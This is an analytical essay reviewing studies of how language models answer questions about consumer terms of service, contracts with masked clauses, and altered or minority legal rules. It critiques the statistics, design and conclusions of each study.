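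The outcome in this regression is a score that combines accuracy with confidence. For each question, Kolt took the probability that GPT-3 gave to its answer and made it negative if the answer was wrong. An answer with a probability of 43 percent scores +43 if correct and −43 if wrong. The table gives the estimates. All 200 results come from runs with the excerpt.

| Characteristic | Estimated effect on the score | Standard error |
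|---|---|---|
| Question names the company | +14.6 | 6.0 |
| Term favours consumers (compared with neutral) | −17.0 | 5.9 |
| Term favours the company (compared with neutral) | +1.8 | 5.0 |
| Each extra 100 characters in the excerpt | −0.17 | 0.13 |
| Each extra point of readability in the excerpt | +0.08 | 0.17 |
| Similarity of wording between question and excerpt | +4.5 | 17.4 |

Only the first two effects are statistically significant, meaning they are large enough relative to their standard errors that they are unlikely to be due to chance. Both remained significant when Kolt replaced the probability with either the difference between the "yes" and "no" probabilities or their ratio. The six characteristics together account for only about 11 percent of the variation in the scores.

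The 14.6 is a gain in a score that depends on both accuracy and confidence, so it doesn't mean that accuracy rose by 14.6 percentage points. Suppose GPT-3 gives every answer a probability of 40 percent and gets 77 percent of them right. Its average score is then 40 × (0.77 − 0.23) = 21.6, close to the actual average of 20.35. The score would rise by about 14.6 if accuracy went up to 95 percent, or if accuracy stayed the same and confidence went up to 67 percent. The regression doesn't distinguish between these. The estimate is also imprecise, as the data are consistent with any effect from about 3 to 26 points.

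Kolt thinks a likely explanation is that the name prompts GPT-3 to recall what it learned about the company in training. Other researchers had shown that language models can memorise specific passages, but Kolt says this explanation needs further testing.

The regression cannot establish whether the company's name triggered recall, mainly because every prompt included the name. Even when the question said only "the service" or "they", the name appeared before the excerpt. The regression therefore compares prompts that give the name once with prompts that repeat it in the question. If one mention is enough to trigger recall, all 200 prompts should have triggered it.

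A company's name in the question could also help a model use the excerpt. Terms of service often refer to the company by name, so a question about what Google will do may be easier to match to the right sentence than one about what "they" will do. The name would then be helping the model read the excerpt rather than recall the terms from memory. Kolt also didn't choose at random which questions would include a name. Those that do may be clearer, or about better-known rules, in ways the regression doesn't account for.

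If recall explains the effect, the name should matter at least as much without the excerpt, because the model then has no other information about the terms. Kolt reports the effect only for runs with the excerpt. A comparison of runs without the excerpt would still involve different questions, so it would be cleaner to ask the same question with and without the name.

### Questions about terms that favour consumers

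Kolt divided the questions by which side the relevant term favours. GPT-3 did well on terms that favour the company, such as YouTube's disclaimer of responsibility for links to other sites, but much worse on terms that protect the customer, such as the New York Times's promise not to charge anyone without prior agreement.

| The term favours | Questions | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | 110 | 92 | 83.6% |
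| Neither side | 45 | 35 | 77.8% |
| The consumer | 45 | 27 | 60.0% |

(The article's appendix prints the first two counts of correct answers in each other's columns, but its percentages match the table above.)

The gap between company and consumer terms is about 24 points. With only 45 questions about consumer terms, the true gap could plausibly be from 8 to 40 points, but it is unlikely to be zero. A model that always gave the answer favoring the company would also show a gap in the same direction, but a much wider one.

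Consumer terms also made up six of the ten lowest-scoring questions, where GPT-3 was confident but wrong. One question was whether any exceptions might allow a customer to copy a Disney product. GPT-3 answered "no", but the terms allow copying with Disney's consent. The phrase "any potential exceptions" in the question strongly hints at "yes", so following that cue would have given the right answer.

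The example also shows how much the categories depended on judgement. A right to copy something if Disney agrees is not worth much, and Kolt admits that Disney might rarely agree. Another confident mistake was about whether Instructure, an education software company, can back up a customer's data without asking. Kolt counts the rule against this as favourable to consumers, but concedes that some people would see automatic backups as a benefit.

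Kolt also found that GPT-3 tended to be more confident when it was right. Over all 200 questions, the correlation was 0.21 to 0.26 depending on the measure (zero means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Kolt found no significant correlation on the 45 questions about consumer terms. But with only 45 questions, a correlation has to reach about 0.29 to be significant, so even one as strong as in the full set would have failed the test.

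Kolt offers three explanations for the gap in accuracy. First, about 82 percent of GPT-3's training data came from web pages. Companies' lawyers usually write the terms of service found there, so GPT-3 may have learned to expect terms that favour the company. Second, even when the relevant sentence in an excerpt protects the consumer, the text around it usually favours the company, which may have influenced the answer. Third, the questions about consumer-friendly terms may have been harder. David Hoffman suggested to Kolt that courts may have examined company-friendly terms more often, which would have led companies to write them more clearly.

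The study doesn't show which of these explanations is right, but a breakdown of its question-only scores by category could help. Kolt reports those scores only for the whole set. If GPT-3 also did worse on consumer terms when it saw only the questions, the surrounding text could not be the whole explanation. The training data would seem less important if the gap appeared only with the excerpts.

Another possible explanation is that GPT-3 preferred one of the two answers. The correct answer to a question about a company-friendly term is often "no", because the company does not accept responsibility or promise a refund. If GPT-3 favoured "no", it would do better in whichever category had more questions with that answer. The regression doesn't control for whether the correct answer is "yes" or "no", so such a preference could account for some of the gap.

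### Harder questions and harder contracts

One of the original questions is whether someone is "allowed to be paid for writing a Wikipedia article" if they disclose who is paying them. In the harder version, the question is whether contributors are "permitted to receive payment in respect of their contributions". Overall, the original questions are at about an eighth-grade reading level and the harder ones at about a twelfth-grade level.

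With the excerpts, GPT-3's accuracy fell from 77 to 68.5 percent. Kolt describes this as nearly ten points, though it is 8.5. The article doesn't report how many individual answers changed, so readers can't tell whether the drop could be due to chance. It is statistically significant under McNemar's test if no more than 75 of the 200 answers switched between right and wrong.

Without the excerpts, accuracy was still 6 points lower on the harder wording than on the plainer wording, so most of the drop may have had little to do with reading the contract. The harder wording seems to have made the questions more difficult in general, or to have removed some of the hints in the plainer wording.

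Kolt contrasts this sensitivity with the regression results for the contracts, where the excerpt's length, its readability, and the similarity between its wording and the question's had no significant effect. Kolt calls this surprising. It is encouraging if it means that GPT-3 can handle long and difficult contracts, but puzzling in a model whose answers depend so much on a question's wording. Kolt suggests that the difference may arise because the question comes last in the prompt, and text near the end can have an outsized influence on what the model predicts next.

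But the regression doesn't show that the contracts' language had no effect on GPT-3's answers. An effect can be statistically insignificant because it is small or because the data are too noisy to measure it. For example, the longest excerpts were about 1,250 words, or some 7,500 characters, longer than the shortest. At −0.165 points per 100 characters, that difference would lower the score by about 12 points, an effect nearly as large as that of naming the company. The range of uncertainty runs from a loss of 31 points to a gain of 6.

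The comparison between questions and contracts has the same problem. Kolt measured the readability of both on the Flesch scale, which uses word and sentence length and gives easier texts a higher score. The original questions score 61.7 and the harder ones 39.5, a difference of 22 points. That change in wording lowered GPT-3's average score (which combines accuracy and confidence) by 6.3. According to the regression, making the contract excerpt 22 points harder to read would lower GPT-3's score by 1.8, but the data fit anything from a drop of 9 to a rise of 6, a range that includes an effect as large as the one for questions.

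The two tests also differed in design. Kolt reworded each question and asked it again, keeping everything else the same. The contract results compare different excerpts with different questions, which makes an effect much harder to detect.

Even if the contracts' length and readability didn't affect GPT-3's answers, it could still have been using their content. A careful lawyer gives the same answer whether a clause is in plain English or legal jargon, as long as it means the same thing. It would be a problem if GPT-3 gave the same answer after the meaning of a clause had changed, but Kolt never changed the meaning of a clause. The 16.5-point gain shows that GPT-3's answers were better with the excerpts, but not how often the decisive sentence was the reason.

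### Limits of the study

Kolt discloses most of the study's limits in the article. One attorney chose the questions and decided the correct answers, and Kolt acknowledges that other lawyers might answer some questions differently or prefer "it depends". The test covered one model and one type of contract. It did not compare GPT-3 with human lawyers or look at how people would use its answers.

Every question in the study had an answer in the excerpt. For studying shortcuts, the most important omission is questions that the excerpt doesn't answer, which would have been a simple check on whether GPT-3 relied on the text. If the excerpt doesn't mention refunds and the model still answers that the company gives none, the answer must have come from somewhere else. The yes/no format made this harder to test because it had no option for questions that the excerpt didn't settle.

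### Later scores on the same questions

When *LegalBench* reused Kolt's questions, some small open models did much better on them than GPT-3 had. The table shows a selection from 2023.

| Model | Approximate size (billions of parameters) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, smaller version | 3 | 93.2 |
| Flan-T5, larger version | 11 | 92.6 |
| LLaMA-2 | 13 | 68.1 |
| WizardLM | 13 | 67.8 |
| LLaMA-2 | 7 | 63.5 |
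| Vicuna | 13 | 37.9 |
| OPT | 13 | 24.8 |

These figures are not directly comparable with GPT-3's 77 percent. *LegalBench* used different prompts and reports balanced accuracy, which is the average of a model's accuracy on questions whose correct answer is "yes" and on those whose correct answer is "no". Always answering "no" scores 50 percent on this measure instead of 55 percent.

Even so, the smaller Flan-T5 model did very well for its size. GPT-3 is almost 60 times larger. Google had given the Flan-T5 models extra training on following instructions and answering questions, which may have mattered more here than size. That training didn't make them reliable on legal tasks in general. In another *LegalBench* test, which involves identifying whether a clause is of a particular type, the smaller model scored zero.

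A score of zero on yes/no questions almost certainly means that the model's replies were not in a form the grader accepted, since answering "yes" or "no" at random would score about 50. The low scores for Vicuna and OPT on the consumer questions probably have a similar cause, and don't show that those models misread the contracts.

The *LegalBench* paper gives no question-only scores for these questions, so we can't estimate how much of Flan-T5's 93 percent came from reading the terms, as we roughly can for GPT-3's 77 percent. A score of 93 percent also leaves little room for better models to show an improvement, because it means disagreeing with the answer key on only about 14 questions in 200. Another lawyer might also disagree with Kolt on some of those.

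A model's training data may also have included the test questions or answers. The models in the table had finished training when the *LegalBench* paper appeared in August 2023, so they cannot have learned the answers from it. They might have been trained on the questions in the online appendix to Kolt's article, which was available by September 2022. Later models could have learned two of the answers from the *LegalBench* paper, which prints them with their questions and excerpts, or all of them from the full set, which is free to download. *LegalBench* doesn't test whether any model has memorised the answers.

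Researchers still use the set, most recently in *LegalDrill* (April 2026). Its 400 questions are 200 pairs, each with two wordings of the same question and the same answer, so the effective sample size is closer to 200. Treating all 400 as independent would make the results look more precise than they are.

The answers are now public, so anyone repeating Kolt's question-only run on a current model would need new questions, and ideally new contracts, such as those in Arbel and Hoffman's 2026 study.

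The old questions could still be useful where a company has changed its terms since November 2020 in a way that changes the correct answer. A model that relied on the published answer key would get those questions wrong, even with the current terms in its prompt.

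## Tests of 2026 models with contracts hidden, masked or reversed

Kolt tested a single model on website terms that were already public. In 2026 two law professors, Arbel and Hoffman, tested six much stronger models on contracts they had probably never seen. The professors hid one clause in each contract, described a dispute that the clause would have settled, and asked the models how the dispute should be decided.

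The decisive clause was missing from every prompt. The models chose the right answer 88 percent of the time when given the rest of the contract, 68 percent when given only its title, and 60 percent when given a version that favoured the other side. Guessing would have scored 25 percent. These scores measure how well a model can predict a missing clause, so they don't show how often a model overlooks a clause that is in its prompt.

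### How masking works

Masking means removing one clause from a document and asking a reader to predict what it said. The idea comes from machine learning, where developers train some models by hiding words in sentences and correcting the models' guesses. Masking is useful for legal research mainly because researchers can check each prediction against the clause the parties wrote. When a contract doesn't mention an event, lawyers can argue for years about what it requires, and there is usually no way to prove either side right.

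Arbel and Hoffman wanted to know how judges should fill real gaps in contracts. Legal scholars have generally assumed that when a contract is silent on a point, its other clauses are poor evidence of what the parties would have agreed to, so judges fall back on general rules or their own views of good policy. Arbel and Hoffman suspected that the other clauses are better evidence than scholars had assumed. For example, a seller who takes on more risk will usually charge more, so the price is a clue to who bears the risk.

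The researchers took three contracts from PACER, the US federal courts' document system, which charges for access and is hard to copy in bulk. They changed the names and wrote a dispute for each contract.

| Contract | Dispute | Effect of the hidden clause |
|---|---|---|
| Artist: a talent agency and a touring rapper | The rapper cancels a show after a fall. Does the agency still earn its commission? | Yes, in full, unless the agency's own gross negligence stopped the show |
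| Contingency Fee: a law firm and an injured worker | The client accepts a $60,000 settlement without telling the firm. Does the firm get paid? | Yes, its full percentage fee |
| Bottles: a bottle maker and a tea company | The tea company forecasts a need for 110,000 extra bottles, then refuses them. Must it pay? | Yes, if the maker held the stock because of an order or forecast and has had it for over three months |

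Each question had four options, two beginning with "yes" and two with "no", and each option gave a different reason or amount. The correct answer was a "yes" for all three contracts. A reader who favoured paying whoever had done the work, and then guessed between the two "yes" options, would score 50 percent on average, so the 25 percent expected from random guessing is a generous baseline.

The human readers were 465 people from an online survey platform, 77 law students, and 48 lawyers and judges with a median of 18.5 years in practice. Arbel and Hoffman used the leading models from when the survey began, because newer ones might have been trained on text about the study. Each model ran 20 times without access to the internet or other tools. Every run included Bottles and one of the other two contracts, with the options in random order.

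### Scores with the rest of the contract

The survey respondents averaged 55 percent and the lawyers 59 percent, with the law students in between. These differences were not statistically significant. Among the models, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100 percent, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.2 and GPT-5.4 scored between 88 and 97. Two Chinese models, Qwen 3.6 and GLM 5.1, scored 82 and 70.

The comparison with people is less impressive than it looks, because few survey respondents will study a long contract as closely as a lawyer with a paying client would. Respondents scored only 32.2 percent on Artist, although another section of the contract included the sentence "A cancellation does not affect the right of Agency to Commission". That sentence left open how much commission was due, but it ruled out both "no" answers. Their score probably reflects how people read long documents in online surveys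 as much as their ability to interpret them.

Lawyers scored 37.5 percent on Bottles, well below the 61.6 percent scored by ordinary respondents. Most of the lawyers who got it wrong answered that the tea company owed money only for signed purchase orders. Arbel and Hoffman call this a sensible guess and very likely the industry's usual rule, but these parties had agreed to something else. People fear that language models will make the same mistake, giving the standard term instead of the one the parties chose.

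The models answered 84 of their 120 Bottles questions correctly, or 70 percent. They may have made some of the 36 errors despite predicting the hidden clause correctly. One wrong option was that the tea company had to pay because the bottle maker had held the bottles for a long time. Holding them for over three months mattered under the clause, so a reader who predicted the clause perfectly could still have picked this option. Arbel and Hoffman acknowledge that the option is tempting, but they prefer the answer based on the forecast because the forecast was why the maker produced the bottles.

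A follow-up question tested whether readers who got the main answer right could also predict a detail of the clause. About 26 percent of people and 54 percent of model runs got both questions right, compared with about 6 percent expected by chance. On Bottles, the follow-up asked what price the maker could charge, and all 84 runs that got the main answer right got this one wrong. Under the hidden clause, the maker could choose between current prices and the cost of raw materials plus storage, but 81 of the 84 runs chose the contract price alone.

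Arbel and Hoffman think the models took this answer from the price list in section 1, and they cite the failure as evidence that the models were not just reciting standard terms. This evidence is weak, because a model without the contract might also expect a buyer to pay the agreed price.

### Scores with only the title

Arbel and Hoffman ran the questions again without the contracts to find out how much the models relied on them. In the prompt, they told the model that the contract was missing because of a user's error and that it should infer the answer as best it could. The model still had the title, the description of the dispute and the four options. The resulting question-only score was 68 percent.

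Arbel and Hoffman estimate that about two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about deals and one-third from the language of the particular contract. The above-chance share gives the same figure:

(68 − 25) / (88 − 25) = 43/63, or about 68 percent

This average combines very different results. Without the contract, accuracy rose slightly on Contingency Fee and Bottles, though not by a statistically significant amount, and dropped almost to chance on Artist. Since the average across the three contracts fell by 20 points, accuracy on Artist must have fallen by at least 60. The share of the above-chance score that remained without the text was therefore about 100 percent for two contracts and close to zero for the third. No contract was near the two-thirds figure, and a different choice of three contracts could have produced a very different average.

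The lack of a fall in scores means different things for the two contracts. The models were almost always right about Contingency Fee when they had the contract, so the text could do little to raise their score, and they may have used it without changing the result. On Bottles, they could have gained another 30 points, but the rest of the contract gave them no net benefit. Either the other clauses held little evidence about forecasts, or the models failed to use it.

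The large drop on Artist, the clearest effect of the text in the three-contract study, is good evidence that the models used that contract. But its visible text nearly answered the question, because it included the revealing sentence about cancellation. When the models had the text, they apparently found that sentence or others like it and drew the right conclusion, which is closer to reading than to predicting a hidden term from a deal's general shape.

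### The reversed contracts

Arbel and Hoffman also rewrote the three contracts, with a model's help, to reverse their direction, so that a contract that had favoured the buyer, for example, now favoured the seller. They kept the questions and options the same. Accuracy fell from 88 to 60 percent, and they take this as evidence that the models were drawing on the text.

Whether the fall in accuracy is evidence depends on which answer Arbel and Hoffman counted as correct, which they never state. In the original Artist contract, the agency gets its full commission. A version that favours the rapper should lead a careful reader to answer "no". If they still marked "full commission" as correct, the fall in accuracy means that some of the models' answers correctly changed. If they marked "no" as correct, 60 percent of the answers followed the new text and 40 percent did not.

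The researchers' own descriptions conflict on whether reversing a contract changed the correct answer. In *Contract MadLibs*, a blog post about the study, Hoffman writes that when the document changes, the models change their prediction "to one that's incorrect". This implies that the original answer remained correct. The article describes the models as "excessively obstinate" on the reversed contracts, which is consistent with either possibility. But it also treats 60 percent as a "working estimate for deals written against the grain", which makes sense only if the correct answer had changed.

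The table shows how much this matters, assuming the models gave the original answer 88 percent of the time before the change.

| | Original answer still correct | Opposite answer now correct |
|---|---|---|
| Score if the models ignored the change | 88% | 12% at most |
| Score if they always followed it | about 0% | about 100% |
| Meaning of the actual 60% | They kept the original answer 60% of the time | They gave the new answer 60% of the time |

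Models that ignored the change would not have scored 60 percent under either answer key, so the new text had some effect. If the original answer stayed correct, the models may only have become confused, because a rewritten contract can contain contradictions, and a model that guesses more often will give the original answer less often. If the opposite answer became correct, confusion is a poor explanation, because random guessing would produce the new answer only 25 percent of the time. The score would then be strong evidence that the models followed the text in most cases.

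Arbel and Hoffman can't draw both of their conclusions from the same accuracy figure. A drop in accuracy shows that the models were using the text only if their answers are scored against the original answer key, but the new key must be used to claim that models are right about 60 percent of the time on reversed deals. A count of the options the models chose before and after the change would settle the question.

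Reversing a contract also loses the main advantage of masking, which is that the parties recorded the answer in the hidden clause. Nobody negotiated or signed the reversed versions, so someone has to decide what the missing clause would have said, and then choose between two "no" options that give different reasons. Researchers who change a single visible clause and state the new answer avoid this problem.

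### Yes/no disputes from securities filings

A model might also do well because it is good at multiple-choice tests. To check this, Arbel and Hoffman collected 145 newly filed agreements from EDGAR, the US Securities and Exchange Commission's public database of company filings. They hid a clause in each, described a dispute in neutral terms, and asked a yes/no question about who should win.

On an initial set of 60 agreements, used to develop the test, the models got 76 percent right from the description of the dispute alone and 82 percent with the contract. The contract added only six points, equivalent to three or four agreements. Chance is 50 percent, so the models got 26 of their 32 points above chance, or 81 percent, without the contract.

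Each question was asked in two separate sessions, once about whether one party should win and once about whether the other should. The answers were consistent about 85 percent of the time. In the remaining cases, the model's verdict changed either because the question named a different party or by chance.

Arbel and Hoffman then looked for disputes where the contract might matter more. For each of the three models that had answered all 145 questions, they counted a dispute as hard if the other two had mostly got it wrong without the contract. On these hard disputes, accuracy was 26 percent without the contract and 49 percent with it. They conclude that the contract helped the models on these disputes.

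The models scored 26 percent on yes/no questions without the contract, far below the 50 percent expected from guessing, because of how the disputes were chosen. Models tend to make the same mistakes, so when two of them get a dispute wrong, the third usually does too. With the contract, the models scored only about 50 percent. Their score would also have risen to that level if the contracts had given them no information about the hidden clauses and the extra text had merely made them answer at random.

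The result therefore shows that adding a contract can make the models abandon a wrong expectation, but not that they worked out the right answer from the contract. Repeating the test with an unrelated contract would help distinguish these possibilities. If the score rose just as much, the content of the right contract could not be the reason for the increase.

Arbel and Hoffman call this analysis exploratory because they defined the hard disputes after collecting the answers. They had tried to identify hard disputes in advance by screening them with two weaker models, but that attempt worked once, failed once and showed no reliable gain from the contract overall. Someone using a model can't sort disputes into hard and easy ones afterwards, because they don't know the correct answers.

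### Recent contracts and shared errors

Three contracts are too few to represent commercial agreements, so Arbel and Hoffman repeated the four-option test on 119 contracts from EDGAR, nearly all filed in 2025 and 2026. This time, a model other than the six being tested prepared the questions. Each of the six models answered once per contract, and together they got 87 percent right. The best scored 92 percent and the worst 84 percent.

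The models are unlikely to have memorised these contracts, because 112 of the 119 appeared after GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 finished training in August 2025. On those 112, the two models scored 91.1 and 88.4 percent, the same as their overall rates. They had surely seen many similar contracts, however, and accuracy was highest for types that follow a template. It was 98 percent for promissory notes and 95 percent for credit agreements, but 76 percent for employment agreements, 67 percent for registration rights (an investor's right to have shares registered for public sale) and 61 percent for indemnification provisions (promises to cover another party's losses).

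Arbel and Hoffman also had a model sort the hidden clauses into standard and unusual terms. The counts in the table are the ones that fit the percentages they report for each group.

| Hidden clause | Contracts | Predictions | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard term | 97 | 582 | 37 | 93.6% |
| Unusual term | 22 | 132 | 53 | 59.8% |
| All | 119 | 714 | 90 | 87.4% |

The unusual terms made up 18 percent of the contracts but accounted for 59 percent of the errors. Experts might sort some of the clauses differently, and Arbel and Hoffman treat the split as only suggestive. But the gap of 34 points is large and in the direction one would expect if the models rely on what contracts normally provide.

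A model that relied only on standard terms would get almost none of the unusual terms right, so 59.8 percent suggests that the models also used something specific to each case. This could have been the other clauses or the question itself. A model wrote the scenarios and answer options to fit the hidden clauses, and its wording may have contained cues. Arbel and Hoffman do not report testing the models on these 119 questions without the contracts, so it is unclear how much the contracts contributed.

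They also point out that 59.8 percent is higher than any human group's score. The margin over the lawyers is less than one point, and the lawyers answered questions about three other contracts. No people took the 119-contract test, so the study doesn't show whether models or lawyers are better at predicting unusual terms in general.

The models tended to make mistakes on the same contracts. All six were right on 87 contracts and all six were wrong on five. If each model had erred independently, at the average rate of 12.6 percent, all six would have been right on only about 53 contracts, and the chance of all six being wrong on even one would have been about one in 2,000. Arbel and Hoffman later checked the five hidden clauses with a model's help and found that each reversed a usual market or legal rule. One let a company pass its licensed rights on to anyone without the owner's consent.

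On two of those five contracts, the six models also chose the same wrong answer. All six agreed on 89 contracts and were right about 87 of them, or 98 percent. Agreement between models is strong evidence that an answer is right when most of the terms are standard, but weaker evidence when a term is unusual, because the models are all biased toward what contracts normally provide and so make the same mistakes. Asking a second model is therefore not an independent check on the first model's answer.

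### Predicting a clause and reading one

None of these experiments included a run with the decisive clause restored. The models scored 59.8 percent on unusual terms without seeing them, and they might do far better if they could. A model could also predict hidden clauses very well and still misread visible ones. If a researcher hid Microsoft's promise to tell customers about changes, a model might reasonably predict that there was no such promise, but giving the same answer with the promise in the prompt would be a failure to read.

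Accuracy with the clause visible is what matters to someone who pastes in a whole contract. Masking resembles another common situation, in which a search system fails to find the right clause or a user pastes in only part of a document. The model then has to answer from the remaining text and what it has learned about typical contracts, and the user may not know that anything is missing. The results suggest that the model will usually be right if the missing term is standard and often wrong if it is unusual.

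### The dispute over models as contract interpreters

Arbel and Hoffman designed their study partly as a reply to critics. They had earlier proposed that courts use language models to help interpret contracts. In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026) objected that the models' answers are unreliable and that, even if they were reliable, nobody has shown that they measure what a contract means.

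Grimmelmann and colleagues' evidence that models are unreliable includes one of Arbel and Hoffman's examples, a prenuptial agreement in which millions of dollars depended on the length of the marriage. The wife had filed for divorce, withdrawn the petition and filed again several years later. When Arbel and Hoffman asked an OpenAI model which filing counted, it gave "second" a probability of about 95 percent and "first" less than 1 percent. Grimmelmann and colleagues put the question to a later version of the model, which favoured "first" by more than two to one. When they then offered the two filings as options A and B, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Sonnet both chose A more than 90 percent of the time, whichever filing it stood for.

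Grimmelmann and colleagues conclude that agreement between models proves little, because models can agree for reasons unrelated to the contract. The models in their example are now old, and Arbel and Hoffman randomised the order of the options in their three-contract study, so a preference for option A could not have raised the scores there. But Arbel and Hoffman's results still support Grimmelmann and colleagues' wider point, because six newer models agreed on wrong answers about unusual terms.

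The objection about meaning is harder to answer. Grimmelmann and colleagues wrote that "no experiment can determine whether a generative method yields correct results", because legal meaning has no agreed answer key. Arbel and Hoffman reply that a hidden clause is one. This is a good reply for the task they tested, and Grimmelmann and colleagues accept that researchers can validate models on tasks with checkable answers, such as finding a particular type of clause.

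Arbel and Hoffman acknowledge that courts may face a different task, because they fill gaps where the parties wrote nothing. A clause the parties wrote can leave traces elsewhere in the contract, as the commission clause did in Artist. Some real gaps exist because the parties disagreed and left the point open, so there is no agreed term to recover. Disputes with predictable outcomes also tend to settle, so the ones that reach a judge may be harder than those in the study.

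In *Contractual Deepfakes*, Mik (2026) opposes using models to interpret contracts because models reproduce common word patterns, while a contract's meaning depends on the particular transaction. If so, models should do worse when a deal needs uncommon wording, which fits the gap between 93.6 and 59.8 percent. The 59.8 percent fits less well, since a model that only repeated common patterns should have got nearly all the unusual terms wrong. Cues in the questions might explain part of that score, but they are unlikely to explain the drop on Artist when the contract was missing, because the question and options stayed the same.

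Mik also argues that a contract's meaning depends on background facts that both parties knew. The study can't test this, because both the evidence and the answer key came from the document. Arbel and Hoffman concede that a model could miss such facts in one-off deals. They mention a dispute between an Orthodox cantor and a Miami Beach hotel over whether the hotel had to hold a second Passover Seder. Orthodox and Reform practices differ, and a model that saw only the contract might not know which the parties had in mind.

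Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, also argue that courts should not treat models as authorities on the ordinary meaning of legal texts. Arbel and Hoffman propose treating a model's prediction as evidence, not as an authority. A lawyer could submit the prediction along with the model's version, the prompt and the settings. The other side could run its own query, and the judge would weigh the results and give reasons. Parties could also name a model in the contract, much as they now choose which state's law applies.

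Grimmelmann and colleagues would let a litigant offer a model's output as evidence, because the other side can challenge it, but they object to judges relying on a model without that challenge. Arbel and Hoffman agree that a judge who wants to use a model to fill a gap in a contract should tell the parties beforehand. But this procedure may not catch errors that models share. If the missing term was unusual, opposing lawyers could query different models and get the same wrong answer, and the judge might take the matching answers as confirmation.

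## Changing the legal text to see whether the answer changes

Arbel and Hoffman hid the clause that settled each dispute, so their models could only predict it. In an altered-document test, the researcher keeps the clause in the prompt but changes what it requires, then asks the same question about both versions. A model that uses the clause should change its answer.

If a model's answer changes when a clause is changed, that is better evidence of reading than a gain in the withheld-document test. When the model is right both with and without the document, the withheld-document test doesn't show where the answer came from. When only the clause is changed, the question, the names of the parties and the model's training are the same for both versions. If the answers differ, and still differ when the researcher repeats the questions, the change in the clause must be the reason.

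### Two leases that differ in one clause

Suppose two leases are identical except for one clause. The first requires the landlord to give 24 hours' notice before entering the flat, while the second lets the landlord enter without notice. The correct answer to "Does the lease allow the landlord to enter without notice?" is "no" for the first lease and "yes" for the second.

A model that ignores the lease has the same information both times, so with random variation switched off, it gives the same answer twice and gets exactly one of the two right. Over 100 such pairs, it scores 50 percent if each question is graded separately and zero if a pair counts only when both answers are correct. The table compares this model with four other hypothetical ones.

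| Imaginary model | Leases requiring notice | Leases allowing entry without notice | All single questions | Complete pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "no" | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Guesses at random | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Uses the lease in 60 pairs, answers "no" in the rest | 100% | 60% | 80% | 60% |
| Makes scattered mistakes | 80% | 80% | 80% | 64% |
| Always uses the lease | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

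The model in the third row scores a respectable 80 percent on single questions, but it misinforms 40 of the 100 tenants whose landlord can walk in unannounced. The lowest pair score that can go with a given single-question score is

complete pairs = 2 × single-question score − 100 = 2 × 80 − 100 = 60 percent

A model scores this minimum when all its mistakes come from giving the same answer for both leases in a pair. The model with scattered mistakes has only a slightly higher pair score, so researchers should also report accuracy on each kind of lease, which distinguishes the two models.

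A complete pair shows that the clause affected the answer, but the model may only have responded to the words "without notice". A third lease, in which the landlord "may never enter without notice", would test for this. Changing an irrelevant clause, such as the notice a tenant must give before moving out, is also useful because the answer should stay the same.

The question has to be about what the lease says, because local law may require notice regardless of the lease. A model that answered "no" for that reason would fail the test even though it gave the tenant useful advice.

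### Four ways to change the text

Researchers can edit a clause, invent a rule, use a real but rare rule, or replace names and citations. Each method can introduce its own faults.

| Change | Should the answer change? | Possible fault |
|---|---|---|
| Edit one clause | Yes | Other parts of the document still reflect the old wording |
| Invent a rule | Yes | The rule is implausible, or simpler than real law |
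| Use a real but rare rule | Yes, compared with the common rule | The model has learned the rule, or the rule is harder to apply |
| Replace names and citations | No | The model recognises the remaining text, or the change removes something relevant |

If a researcher edits the entry clause but forgets a schedule at the back that still promises 24 hours' notice, the lease contradicts itself. A model that keeps its old answer may have taken it from the schedule. The researcher also has to settle the new correct answer before running the test, and it is not clear that Arbel and Hoffman did this for their reversed contracts.

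Clumsy edits can also make models less likely to follow a text. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) compares two earlier experiments on facts that models had already learned. When Longpre and colleagues (2021) changed only a name in a passage, models still gave the answer from their training about 47 percent of the time. When Xie and colleagues (2024) used fluent new passages, models followed them about 96 percent of the time. Jeripity Venkata attributes the gap to the coherence of the passages, but newer models may explain part of it, since the second experiment came three years later.

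### Common, rare and invented rules

American states often disagree on the same legal question. Doyle and Tucker used these disagreements to test language models in *Using Differences in State Law to Test Whether LLMs Reason or Remember*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference. They compared majority rules, which most states follow, with minority rules, which few do, and with hypothetical rules, which no state has adopted. A model's training data should contain the most about majority rules, less about minority rules and the least about hypothetical ones.

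The rules covered damages (the money a court awards), hearsay (the use of out-of-court statements as evidence) and agreements not to work for a competitor. Each area had 8 to 12 sets of facts, written so that the outcome depended on which rule was used. Every prompt began with an instruction to act as a legal expert answering an exam question, followed by one rule and one set of facts. The facts were straightforward, and each rule led to a definite result, so a model that simply applied the rule in its prompt should have done equally well on all three kinds of rule.

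Models did best on majority rules and worst on minority rules, with hypothetical rules in between. Familiarity alone would have put the hypothetical rules last, since they were new to the models. Doyle and Tucker suggest that a more common rule can interfere with an uncommon one that contradicts it.

Agreements not to compete show how this might happen. Most states enforce them if they are reasonable, but California enforces almost none. A model given the California rule may still assess whether the agreement's length and area are reasonable, because most legal writing on the subject does.

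But hypothetical rules contradict the majority rule too, so contradiction alone can't explain why scores were lower for minority rules than for hypothetical ones. Perhaps minority rules share more vocabulary with the majority rule and are easier to confuse with it, or an obviously invented rule prompts the model to stick to the text. The hypothetical rules may also have been easier to apply. With at most 36 sets of facts, the order of the three scores could depend partly on which rules Doyle and Tucker picked. Their abstract gives that order but not the gaps between the scores.

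A much larger study of Chinese court judgments found a similar preference for one of two competing rules when models weren't given the law. China's Civil Code replaced several older statutes in 2021, but the older law still governs many disputes about earlier events. In *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 51,956 judgments issued after the change. They gave nine models the facts and the plaintiff's claims from samples of these cases and asked which provisions applied.

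All nine models scored above 70 percent when the new Code governed and below 25 percent when the older law did. Most of the errors, 69 to 94 percent depending on the model, came from applying the new Code to a case under the old law. The models did know the old law, since they were right 88 to 100 percent of the time when shown a provision and asked which statute it came from.

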